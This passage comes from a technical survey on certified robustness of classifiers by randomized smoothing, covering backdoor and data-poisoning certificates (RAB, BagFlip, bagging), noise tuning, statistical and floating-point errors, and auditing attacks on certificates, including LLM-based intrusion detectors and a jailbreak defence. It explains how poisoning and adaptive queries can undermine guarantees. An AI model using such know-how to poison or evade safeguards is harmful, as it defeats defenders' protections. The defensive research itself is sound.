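All the methods above need a list of transformations. The method of Niazi and colleagues from the previous section instead shapes its noise according to how an image's 500 nearest neighbours vary. Along a direction in which the neighbours have variance λ, the noise has standard deviation σ√λ. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends σΦ⁻¹(p)√λ along each direction.

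The certified region already covers combined changes. If lighting varies along one direction and expression along another, a change in both is safe if the two amounts, each divided by its radius and then squared, sum to less than 1. The order of the changes doesn't matter because the region consists of final images, however the adversary produced them.

One test was to recognise a smile in photographs of faces. At σ = 1, certified accuracy was 86%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, which always answered "no smile". At σ = 0.5, the figures were 92% and 45%. For labelling the parts of a face pixel by pixel, they were 84% and 27% at σ = 0.5.

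These comparisons overstate the new method's advantage. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that the same σ means much less total noise when it applies only along a few directions and in proportion to their variance. They also count an image as certified if its region has any size at all, instead of requiring it to cover a stated budget. Each vote used 100 copies, so even a unanimous vote certifies only up to 1.5σ√λ in each direction. The results show that the classifier handles this kind of noise well, but not that it withstands larger attacks of a given kind.

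The method as published offers almost no protection against an adversary who combines a natural change with pixel noise. The 500 neighbours span at most 499 directions, while even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The smoothing noise is zero in the remaining directions, so the certificate allows no change there. Altering a single pixel will usually move the image outside the certified region. A rotation will generally do so too, because the rotated images follow a curve and the estimated directions are straight.

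Adding a little ordinary pixel noise would fix this but lower p. If its standard deviation is τ, the total noise has variance σ²λ + τ² along each estimated direction and τ² along all the others. The Gaussian certificate applies to this noise without a new proof. One vote would then cover natural variation combined with a small pixel attack, as long as the defender uses the same noise shape for clean and altered images.

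## Covering poisoned training data as well as altered test inputs

All the certificates so far treat the trained base classifier as fixed. An adversary who can alter the training data can change the classifier itself, and the certificates then apply to the altered classifier's votes. In a *backdoor attack*, the adversary adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and relabels them. The trained model then tends to return the new label for any test image that contains the trigger.

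A test-time certificate is still correct for a poisoned model. If the certified radius at a clean image is larger than the trigger's norm, adding the trigger can't change the prediction. But poisoning can make the radii much smaller. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) altered CIFAR-10 training images of ships, changing each pixel value by at most 3% of its range and leaving the labels correct. At σ = 0.25, the average certified radius for ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships with a correct certified prediction fell from 86% to 27%. With two training methods designed to enlarge certified radii, the average fell less, from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27.

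The smoothed classifier had actually become fragile. An ordinary attack needed an average change of only 0.13, compared with 1.75 before the poisoning. A defender who certifies the poisoned model sees the small radii but can't tell what radii clean data would have given.

### RAB: noise on the training set

Rosenfeld and colleagues' approach of treating training and prediction as one function also works here. Let h(x, D) be the class that a model returns for the test image x after training on the data set D. Smoothing then needs noise on both arguments. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, do this in four steps:

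1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every training image and train a model on the result.
2. Repeat this with fresh noise until there are enough models, for example 1,000.
3. For each model, generate one noise vector from a hash of the model file, and add it to every test image that the model classifies.
4. Count one vote per model and compute a lower bound on p.

Their general theorem covers changes to the test image, the training set or both. For independent Gaussian noise it gives the ellipse again. If the adversary changes training image i by δᵢ and the test image by Ω, and the noise levels are σ_D for training and σ_x for testing, the condition is

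(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …)/σ_D² + ‖Ω‖²/σ_x² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

Suppose the noise levels are equal and the same trigger of length t appears in r training images and in the test image. The condition becomes t√(r + 1) < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the test image counts the same as one more poisoned training image.

Weber and colleagues' experiments use a narrower certificate. It holds the test image fixed, including any trigger, and guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer as it would have without the patterns in the training images, provided that t√r < σΦ⁻¹(p). It doesn't guarantee that a test image gets the same class with and without the trigger. It also doesn't cover label changes, because the comparison training set keeps the adversary's wrong labels.

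The hash makes the test noise a fixed part of each model, so the noise plays no role in this proof. It is added to improve accuracy, because models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding it raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%. The ellipse suggests that independent test noise would not weaken the bound, contrary to what Weber and colleagues say, because at the same p an unchanged test image adds nothing to the left side. Drawing each model's test noise at random therefore seems better, since the same models could then also be used to certify against a trigger in the test image.

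| Dataset | Models | σ | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.5 | 93% | 93% | 23.1–24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 59–61% | 57% | 24.1–24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 0.2 | 93–95% | 92% | 9.2–15.9% |

The ranges cover three triggers: one pixel, four pixels and a faint pattern over the whole image. Certified accuracy here counts only test images whose trigger fooled the undefended model, so it isn't comparable with the certified accuracies in earlier sections.

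All the triggers had length 0.1, the same as changing one pixel value by 26 of its 255 levels. This number of models is too small to certify against much stronger triggers. At α = 0.001, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a total length of 2.46σ, or 0.49 at σ = 0.2. That covers at most 24 training images with a trigger of length 0.1, and no images in which a pixel value changes over its whole range.

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on only 0.1% of the training data, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers only those images, so the pretraining data must be trustworthy.

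### BagFlip: subsampling and random feature changes

RAB's budget limits the total length of the changes to the training data, so it suits faint changes better than a few strongly altered examples. Subsampling handles those examples. In *bagging*, each model trains on a small random sample of the training set, and the models vote on the label. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) certifies this vote against poisoned training data.

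Bagging works like hiding noise. Suppose an adversary alters r of the n training examples, and each bag contains k examples drawn with replacement. The share of bags with at least one altered example is then Δ = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ. If the top class had a share p of the vote, it keeps at least p − Δ. With p = 0.99 and bags of 100 from the 60,000 MNIST images, the prediction is certified against up to 402 poisoned images, or 0.67% of the training set, however much each one changes. Bagging does not protect against changes to the test image.

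*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) adds a second kind of noise. It first sorts feature values into a few categories, such as black and white for MNIST pixels. Each feature in the bag and in the test input then keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise switches to a different value at random. Unlike RAB's noise, this noise can also change training labels. Each model trains on one noisy bag and votes once on one noisy test input, so this is a joint vote.

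A poisoned example in a bag no longer reveals the adversary's change, because the noise could have produced the same values. Let γ be the probability that a feature switches to one particular other value. Among the features where the clean and altered data differ, let t be the number in a noisy sample that match the altered data minus the number that match the clean data. The sample is then (ρ/γ)ᵗ times as likely under the altered data as under the clean data. The worst-case classifier votes wrongly on the samples with the highest t.

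For black-and-white images with ρ = 0.8, γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 4ᵗ. If the adversary changes one pixel of the test image and leaves the training set alone, a wrong-vote share of 1% can grow to 4%. Changing two pixels can raise it to 16%, and changing three can raise it to 52%, a majority.

When the adversary also poisons the training set, the certificate covers fewer poisoned images if the triggers are larger. The table shows approximate limits for p = 0.99 and bags of 100, assuming that the adversary doesn't change labels and that the same pixel limit applies to each altered image.

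| Pixels changed per image | Poisoned share, test image unchanged | Poisoned share, test image also changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Any number | 0.67% | none |

For small triggers, also certifying against changes to the test image lowers the share of poisoned training images the certificate can tolerate by about one percentage point. When 1% of the training images are poisoned, a bag of 100 contains one poisoned image on average. Altering the test image has about the same effect, because it adds one altered image to every vote. Larger bags make the models more accurate, but each poisoned image then appears in more bags.

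Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler but looser formula for attacks that alter only the training data. It requires the number of poisoned examples times the number of features changed in each to stay below a constant, so doubling the number of changed features halves the number of poisoned examples allowed. For a one-pixel change at the settings above, the formula certifies 1.9% instead of 3.5%.

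The experiments show the same trade-off. When the test image was unchanged, the method with ρ = 0.8 certified 46% of MNIST images against one changed pixel in 1% of the training images, while bagging certified none. Bagging did better against arbitrary changes to 0.53% of the training images, certifying 61% compared with 39%, because the feature noise lowers accuracy.

Certificates that cover both poisoned training data and altered test inputs work well only on easy tasks. In distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, BagFlip with ρ = 0.8 certified 96.5% of test images at 1.5% poisoning, while RAB certified none. On two classes of CIFAR-10, the best setting certified 29% at 0.2% poisoning. On all ten classes, certified accuracy was zero even without poisoned training images.

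The number of models may explain part of that last result. Zhang and colleagues sort CIFAR-10 values into four categories, and one of their noise levels is ρ = 0.9. With these settings, certifying against a single changed value in the test image requires p above 0.981. They trained 1,000 models and divided the failure probability among 10,000 test images and ten classes, so even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on p of only about 0.982.

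### Counting training runs and predictions

Let M be the number of noisy training sets and N the number of noisy copies of one test input. The table shows the work needed to certify that input. In the joint vote, each model labels a single noisy copy, so N equals M.

| Construction | Training runs | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint vote, fresh model per sample | M | M |
| Nested vote, training noise outside | M | M × N |
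| Nested vote, test noise outside, fresh models | M × N | M × N |
| Nested vote, test noise outside, shared models | M | M × N |

If the outer layer of smoothing is over training noise, each model takes an inner vote over N noisy test inputs, whereas an outer layer over test noise requires an inner vote over M models for each noisy input. Zhang and colleagues took about 16 hours to train 1,000 MNIST models on one graphics card. At that rate, training M = 1,000 new models for each of N = 10,000 noisy test inputs would take about 18 years for one image.

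Sharing the same M models among all the outer samples avoids this. Dividing the inner votes' share of α by N keeps the certificate valid, because the union bound holds even when the inner votes are dependent. The alternative from the section on nested votes, subtracting a bound on the inner error rate, can't be used with shared models because it requires independent inner votes.

After that change, both nested orders take 1,000 training runs and 10 million predictions. With the training noise outside, the limits are 2.43σ_D for the training data and 2.98σ_x for the test input, compared with 2.13σ_D and 3.17σ_x with the test noise outside. These figures assume Gaussian noise, unanimous votes and α = 0.001 split equally between the stages. Putting the training noise outside is the better default, because the scarce training runs then don't have to meet the stricter inner error probability.

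With 1,000 models and equal budgets, a joint vote can certify at most 1.74 standard deviations per source. The nested vote can certify considerably more from the same number of training runs, provided most models classify noisy test inputs reliably.

### Reusing the models for other test inputs

The training noise doesn't depend on the test input, so a defender can train the models once and use them for many inputs. For any one input chosen independently of the models, the votes are still independent samples and the failure probability is still α. But the errors are no longer independent across inputs, so an unlucky set of models can produce many wrong certificates at once.

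Zhang and colleagues give each of the m inputs' certificates a failure probability of α/m, so that all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 unanimous votes, α = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this correction lowers the bound on p from 0.993 to 0.984 and the Gaussian limit from 2.46σ to 2.14σ. The loss is small compared with the work of training 1,000 new models for each input, which would take 10 million models in total.

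The correction works only if the number of inputs is fixed in advance and nobody chooses the inputs by studying the models. An adversary who can query the deployed system could search for an input on which the vote of these 1,000 models differs from the ideal vote. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that probabilistic defences must retrain their models after a fixed number of predictions.

Deterministic defences don't have this limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a hash function to divide the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. Adding or removing one example affects only one model, so the margin of the models' vote gives a certificate without sampling error, though only for changes to the training data.

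A defender could extend the method by giving each model an inner vote over noisy test inputs. Suppose 180 of the 250 models return the top class with a certified radius above the test budget. Adding or removing 54 training examples still leaves at least 126 of those 180 models unaffected, which is a majority of the 250. There is never a statistical reason to replace the 250 models, although the inner votes still have a failure probability.

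A poisoned training set also affects all predictions at once. Certificates for single inputs don't account for this, because each is computed for the poisoning that is worst for its own input, while the adversary has to choose one training set for all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses integer programming to calculate how many predictions a single poisoned set can change. This number is more relevant to a defender who cares about overall accuracy.

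### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent work certifies only against poisoned training data. *Cert-SSB* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), like RAB's experiments, aims to guarantee the same answer whether or not the training data contained the trigger. It keeps RAB's many models but chooses a separate noise level for each image, using gradient ascent to increase that image's certified radius. The best level was found to vary widely. With a model trained at σ = 1, one MNIST test image had its largest radius, about 1.5, at σ = 0.8. The usual certificate assumes a fixed noise level, so the method stores the certified regions and adjusts them so that those of different images don't overlap.

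*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows a single training run step by step and computes bounds on every parameter value that the allowed changes to the training data could produce, without smoothing or large ensembles. The guarantee applies to an ordinary training procedure and has no sampling error, but the bounds have to stay tight through the whole run. Covering altered test inputs as well would require a verifier that accepts ranges for both parameters and inputs.

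Other work addresses a different threat or goal. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies learning from data that arrive over time, against an adaptive adversary. *RPP* (2026) certifies the detection of poisoned samples rather than predictions.

The 2026 privacy-profile method described earlier is the most useful recent tool for a guarantee that covers both poisoned training data and altered test inputs. It can combine a bound for noisy training with one for noisy test inputs.

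## Setting the noise levels and checking the certificate

A defender who certifies against several sources has to set a noise level for each. As with a single source, more noise increases that source's budget at a given p but lowers p. In a joint vote, a lower p also reduces every other source's budget.

In the earlier example with a video frame (σ₁ = 0.5) and a sound clip (σ₂ = 0.1), suppose that doubling σ₂ lowers p from 0.99 to 0.90.

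| σ₂ | p | Frame budget, sound unchanged | Sound budget, frame unchanged | p needed to certify 0.5 and 0.1 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.921 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.868 |

Doubling the sound noise increases the sound budget by only 10% and shrinks the frame budget by 45%. The extra noise certifies new combinations only where the adversary changes the sound by more than 0.224 and the frame by less than 0.31. If p had dropped below 0.878, both budgets would have shrunk.

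The defender can use the last column of the table to tune the noise. The defender first chooses the budgets the guarantee should cover, here 0.5 for the frame and 0.1 for the sound. These budgets set a minimum p for each pair of noise levels, and the best pair is the one with which the classifier gets the most held-out inputs right with p above that pair's minimum. The defender should fix the pair before certifying any test input.

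The average certified radius is a poor target for tuning because a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. For example, a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same class is right on 10% of them. With 100,000 unanimous votes for each image, it certifies those 10% to a radius of 3.81σ, so its average is 0.38σ. At σ = 2 the average is 0.76, which is higher than the 0.742 of Nandi and colleagues' trained Gaussian vote. The paper recommends reporting the distribution of p over the test inputs instead. That distribution suits a joint vote because readers can use it to work out certified accuracy for any combination of budgets.

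### Training on the noise used for certification

A base classifier trained without the smoothing noise usually has a low p, whatever the noise levels. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured this effect on two language models that use a description of a network connection to label it as normal or as a type of attack. Li applied Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 only to features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0.05.

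| Dataset | Model | Chance level | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 25% | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 25% | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 33% | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 33% | 56.7% | 100% |

Without noise in training, certified accuracy was between 14% and 33% in three of the four settings, no better than chance. The only change for the last column was adding two noisy copies of every training example.

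With two copies, certified accuracy on a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, was only 4% for LLaMA3 and 10% for Qwen3. Using four copies raised these figures to 76% and 69%, but lowered LLaMA3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%, so the number of copies needs tuning too.

Adding a second noise source without retraining can sharply reduce certified accuracy. In one of Li's comparisons, LLaMA3 was trained with noise on the 14 attacker-controlled features of CIC-IDS-2018. When Li added equally strong noise to the other 11 features, certified accuracy fell from 76% to 4%, and abstentions rose from 8% to 68%. A model trained with noise on all 25 features reached 57%, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between training and certification. Weaker noise on the other features, with a standard deviation of 0.05, changed certified accuracy by at most two percentage points in any setting.

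A model for a joint vote should therefore train on copies that carry the noise for all sources together. The noise level seems to need a less exact match between training and certification. The same LLaMA3 model, trained at σ = 0.25, certified 79% at σ = 0.5 and 67% at σ = 1, so it is reasonable to try several noise levels with one trained model before training separate models for the most promising levels.

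These experiments were small, with at most 40 connections per class and one training run per model, and Li advises caution about differences below four or five points. The gains from noisy training are far larger than that, but they may not carry over to every type of model. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, certified 74% on RT-IoT2022 without any noise in training.

Noise that removes text causes a similar problem. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) finds that a standard language model behaves much less consistently when large parts of its input are missing. Removing more text improves the theoretical guarantee but makes the system less useful. The proposed remedy is again fine-tuning the model on the smoothing noise.

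### Why each input can't simply have its own noise level

The best noise level varies from one input to another, but trying several on each test input and keeping the one with the largest radius can produce a false certificate. Suppose σ = 0.5 gives the largest radius for a clean image, 1.16. The adversary changes the image by 0.01, and now σ = 0.25 gives the largest radius, but with a different winning class. The certificate didn't rule out this change because it applies only to votes at σ = 0.5.

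Some earlier methods dealt with this by storing a region around each test input and using the same noise level for any later input that fell inside it. The result for each input then depends on which inputs came before it, so the system can't process inputs in parallel.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun and colleagues, December 2025), the two-vote method introduced earlier, avoids the stored regions by certifying the choice of σ itself. The first vote chooses σ from a short list, and R_σ is the radius within which that choice stays the same. Within R_σ, the second vote is ordinary smoothing with a fixed σ, so the smaller of the two votes' radii is safe to certify. Outside R_σ, the choice of σ may vary in any way.

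The first vote also needs noise, at its own fixed level. Sun and colleagues set this level at least as high as the largest σ on the list, so that R_σ doesn't limit the result unnecessarily. Splitting the failure probability between the votes has almost no effect on the radius. At σ = 1, with 99% of 100,000 votes for the top class, an equal split lowers it from 2.2900 to 2.2877. The method adds modest computation at test time, but training takes a lot of computation on large datasets, because the model behind the first vote is trained on examples of the best noise level. Finding those levels for ImageNet took 128 graphics cards 42 hours.

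The comparison with fixed noise is less favourable than the one with earlier adjustable methods. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Chosen per image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

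Up to radius 1.25, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than a σ chosen for each image, even though only the per-image method had a classifier fine-tuned for the task. If the defender knows the required budget, a fixed σ suited to that budget is the better choice. Choosing σ per image is worthwhile for a system that needs some guarantee at both small and large radii.

The same theorem extends to two sources. The first vote would add noise to both the frame and the sound and select a pair (σ₁, σ₂) from a list. A combination of budgets is then safe if it lies inside both votes' certified regions.

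### Limits that tuning can't remove

No choice of noise gives a large budget on high-resolution images against an adversary who may change every pixel by a small amount. Yang and colleagues prove this for any certificate that uses only p. They require that a class with a clear majority keep it under every change smaller than ε, and that at least one base classifier can still tell apart two inputs a distance of 1 or more from each other after the noise is added. Without the second condition, a defender could add so much noise that all inputs look alike. Under these conditions, ε in the ℓ∞ norm can't exceed a constant times 1/√d for inputs with d values. This limit applies to every noise distribution, including those that vary from input to input.

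Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, its ℓ2 radius is 1.16, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.16/√d. That is about 5 of 255 levels for a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one level for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

In a joint vote, an ℓ∞ budget of ε counts as a Euclidean length of ε√d in the ellipse. On a CIFAR-10 frame, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 2 levels uses 0.43 of the 1.16 image budget and leaves 93% of the sound budget. On an ImageNet frame, the same change has a length of 3.04, which is far outside the ellipse even if the sound is unchanged.

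This limit has little effect on inputs with few features. The attacker controls 14 to 27 features, so Li converts an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 to Euclidean lengths between 0.19 and 0.26. At those lengths, certified accuracy was between 55% and 100% across the three datasets. The RT-IoT2022 results are from the models with four noisy copies.

Yang and colleagues mention two possible ways around the limit. One is to measure more about the base classifier than p, as an earlier method does, but that method takes about 100 times as long. The other is to make better use of the additional classes when there are more than two, since their theorem is about two. Current certificates compare only the two most likely classes, so the limit still applies to them.

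### Errors that make a certificate false

In a nested vote, choosing the inner budget r_B after sampling makes false certificates more likely. Suppose the defender looks at the inner radii, computes the outer radius for 20 values of r_B, and reports the best result. If each calculation uses α = 0.005, the union bound guarantees only that the total failure probability is at most 0.1. To avoid this, the defender can choose r_B on held-out inputs or divide α among the 20 values. With 200 unanimous outer samples, dividing α lowers the maximum outer radius from 1.94σ_A to 1.74σ_A. This division is in addition to the one among the inner votes.

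Reusing the selection samples to estimate p is a similar mistake. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of exactly one half, so no radius is safe. With separate samples, the chance of a false certificate is at most α. If the defender picks the class with more votes and then uses the same votes for the lower bound, the chance is up to 2α, because either class can get too many votes by chance. Reuse does little harm when one class is far ahead, but separating the samples takes little extra work. Li uses 20 copies to select the class and 200 to estimate p, and Zargarbashi and colleagues use 50 and 1,950.

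A simulation can reveal both mistakes. The defender replaces the model with a random number generator whose true probabilities are known, then runs the complete procedure many times, including every choice it involves, and counts the false certificates. Without a neural network, 100,000 runs are quick. At α = 0.001, a valid procedure should produce no more than about 100 false certificates in those runs. In the example with two equally likely classes, reusing the samples would produce nearly 200.

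**Floating-point error.** The proofs treat noise as exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, adjacent numbers are 2⁻³³ apart near 0.001 and 2⁻²⁵ apart just below 0.5. Adding noise of about 0.001 to a black pixel with value 0 can produce any of the finely spaced numbers near 0.001. If the adversary raises the pixel to 0.5, getting the same result takes noise of about −0.499, and the sum can only be a multiple of 2⁻²⁵. A base classifier that uses the last digits could therefore often distinguish a clean copy from an attacked one, even though the certificate treats their distributions as largely overlapping.

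An ordinary network is unlikely to learn this trick, but the certificate is supposed to hold for every base classifier. For images stored in whole levels from 0 to 255, the defender can fix the problem by rounding the Gaussian noise to whole levels before adding it to the stored values. This gives the same result as adding exact noise and then rounding the noisy pixel. That rounding can count as part of the base classifier, so the usual radius still applies. To test an existing system, the defender can run the vote with and without rounded noise. If p clearly differs, the model depends on digits it should not be using. The defender should also round the final radius down.

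Another error is to quote each source's largest budget as if both held at the same time. The defender can easily detect this by putting both budgets into the joint map together and checking whether the result is above the threshold.

With one budget set to zero, the joint certificate must reduce to the single-source certificate with the same p. For two Gaussian sources, r₂ = 0 must give r₁ < σ₁Φ⁻¹(p). This test would catch the factor of two in Korzh and colleagues' printed algorithm. The defender should run it at several noise levels, because some errors vanish at σ = 1, such as the adaptive denoising method's filter budget of 1/σ instead of 1/σ². For a nested vote, the matching test is to set the outer noise to zero. All ballots are then identical, and the result should equal the inner certificate.

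A computer can also check the proof. Sun and colleagues formalized all the proofs for *Dual Randomized Smoothing* in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. This rules out a mistake in the theorem, but the code that computes the certificates can still implement it incorrectly.

### Attacking the certificate

Attacking the classifier inside the certified region tests the certificate independently. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for the inputs most likely to fail. They give a few training images, called canaries, a wrong label, train the model, and then search for a small change that restores the original label. On a network trained to resist attacks but without a certificate, an ordinary attack succeeded on 37% of the images the network had classified correctly. With the same budget, the search restored the original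 label for 91% of the canaries the network had learned.

For certified models, Jung and Szyller search for a change within the certified radius that alters the prediction, because one such change disproves that certificate. A smaller certified radius on a canary is a weaker guarantee, but it is not a violation.

To confirm a counterexample to a smoothing certificate, the defender needs enough noisy copies to show that the top class's true probability is below the threshold. One finite vote with the wrong outcome isn't enough, because the certificate is about the ideal vote. A confirmed counterexample disproves that certificate but not the method, since α allows for a few false certificates.

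For a stacked certificate, the attack should change all sources at once, with budgets near the edge of the certified region, as in the attacks on the safety filter. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the certificate is correct, because a better attack might have succeeded.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, for three main reasons. First, a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the input, a problem they call "detection without distinction". They also find that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes. Lastly, users may take more risks because they expect too much from a "guaranteed" defence.

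Certifying whatever input arrives, as Zargarbashi and colleagues do, largely resolves the first objection. If the adversary stayed within the budget, the certificate ensures that the prediction is the same as for the clean input, so the defender doesn't need to know whether an attack took place.

With several perturbations of one image, this answer requires some care about order. Suppose the adversary adds b to the brightness and then multiplies the contrast by e^k. The received image is y = e^k(x + b), so the clean one is

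x = e^(−k)y − b.

Recovering the clean image requires changing the contrast first and then the brightness. The certificate for the received image therefore has to cover the reverse of the adversary's order. For a caption and a picture, the defender reverses each change separately.

The objection still holds in part, because an adversary who exceeds the budget can push an input deep into the wrong class, where it may get a large certified radius. A certificate can't detect this, so it needs to be paired with another check, such as the anomaly detectors that Yan and colleagues use.

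Work on network traffic partly answers the question of criteria, because it starts from what an attacker can do. Li limits the guarantee to the features an attacker can set and expresses it in terms of the attacker's budget. Yan and colleagues object that earlier traffic certificates handled mixtures of padding, delays and inserted packets poorly. For images, it is much harder to say what an attacker would do, and a small Euclidean radius has no obvious practical meaning.

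The concern about expectations becomes more pressing as cheaper certificates replace the usual kind. Zargarbashi and colleagues let a quick rule, such as a minimum confidence on one noisy copy, decide whether to approve a prediction. They set the rule's strictness using a set of unlabelled clean inputs, so that on average at most a share α of future inputs are approved with a prediction that an attack has changed. (Here α is a rate over inputs, not the chance of a sampling error.)

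On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and α = 0.05, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 passes through the model per image. The quick rule accepted 56% with 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Using the full certificate only for images the quick rule did not accept raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes per image.

The rule uses the worst-case map to account for attacks. To keep the rate below 5% under attack, the simplest version requires a rate of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%, on noisy copies of the clean inputs. For two sources, the rule could use a joint map instead. With Gaussian noise and a budget of one standard deviation for each source, the permitted rate drops to 0.11%, and the defender needs at least 900 clean inputs to establish it, even if none fails.

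This guarantee holds on average over inputs and over choices of the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it doesn't hold for any individual input, class or group. An ordinary smoothing certificate applies to one particular input, so a system that uses both should show users which kind of guarantee they are getting.
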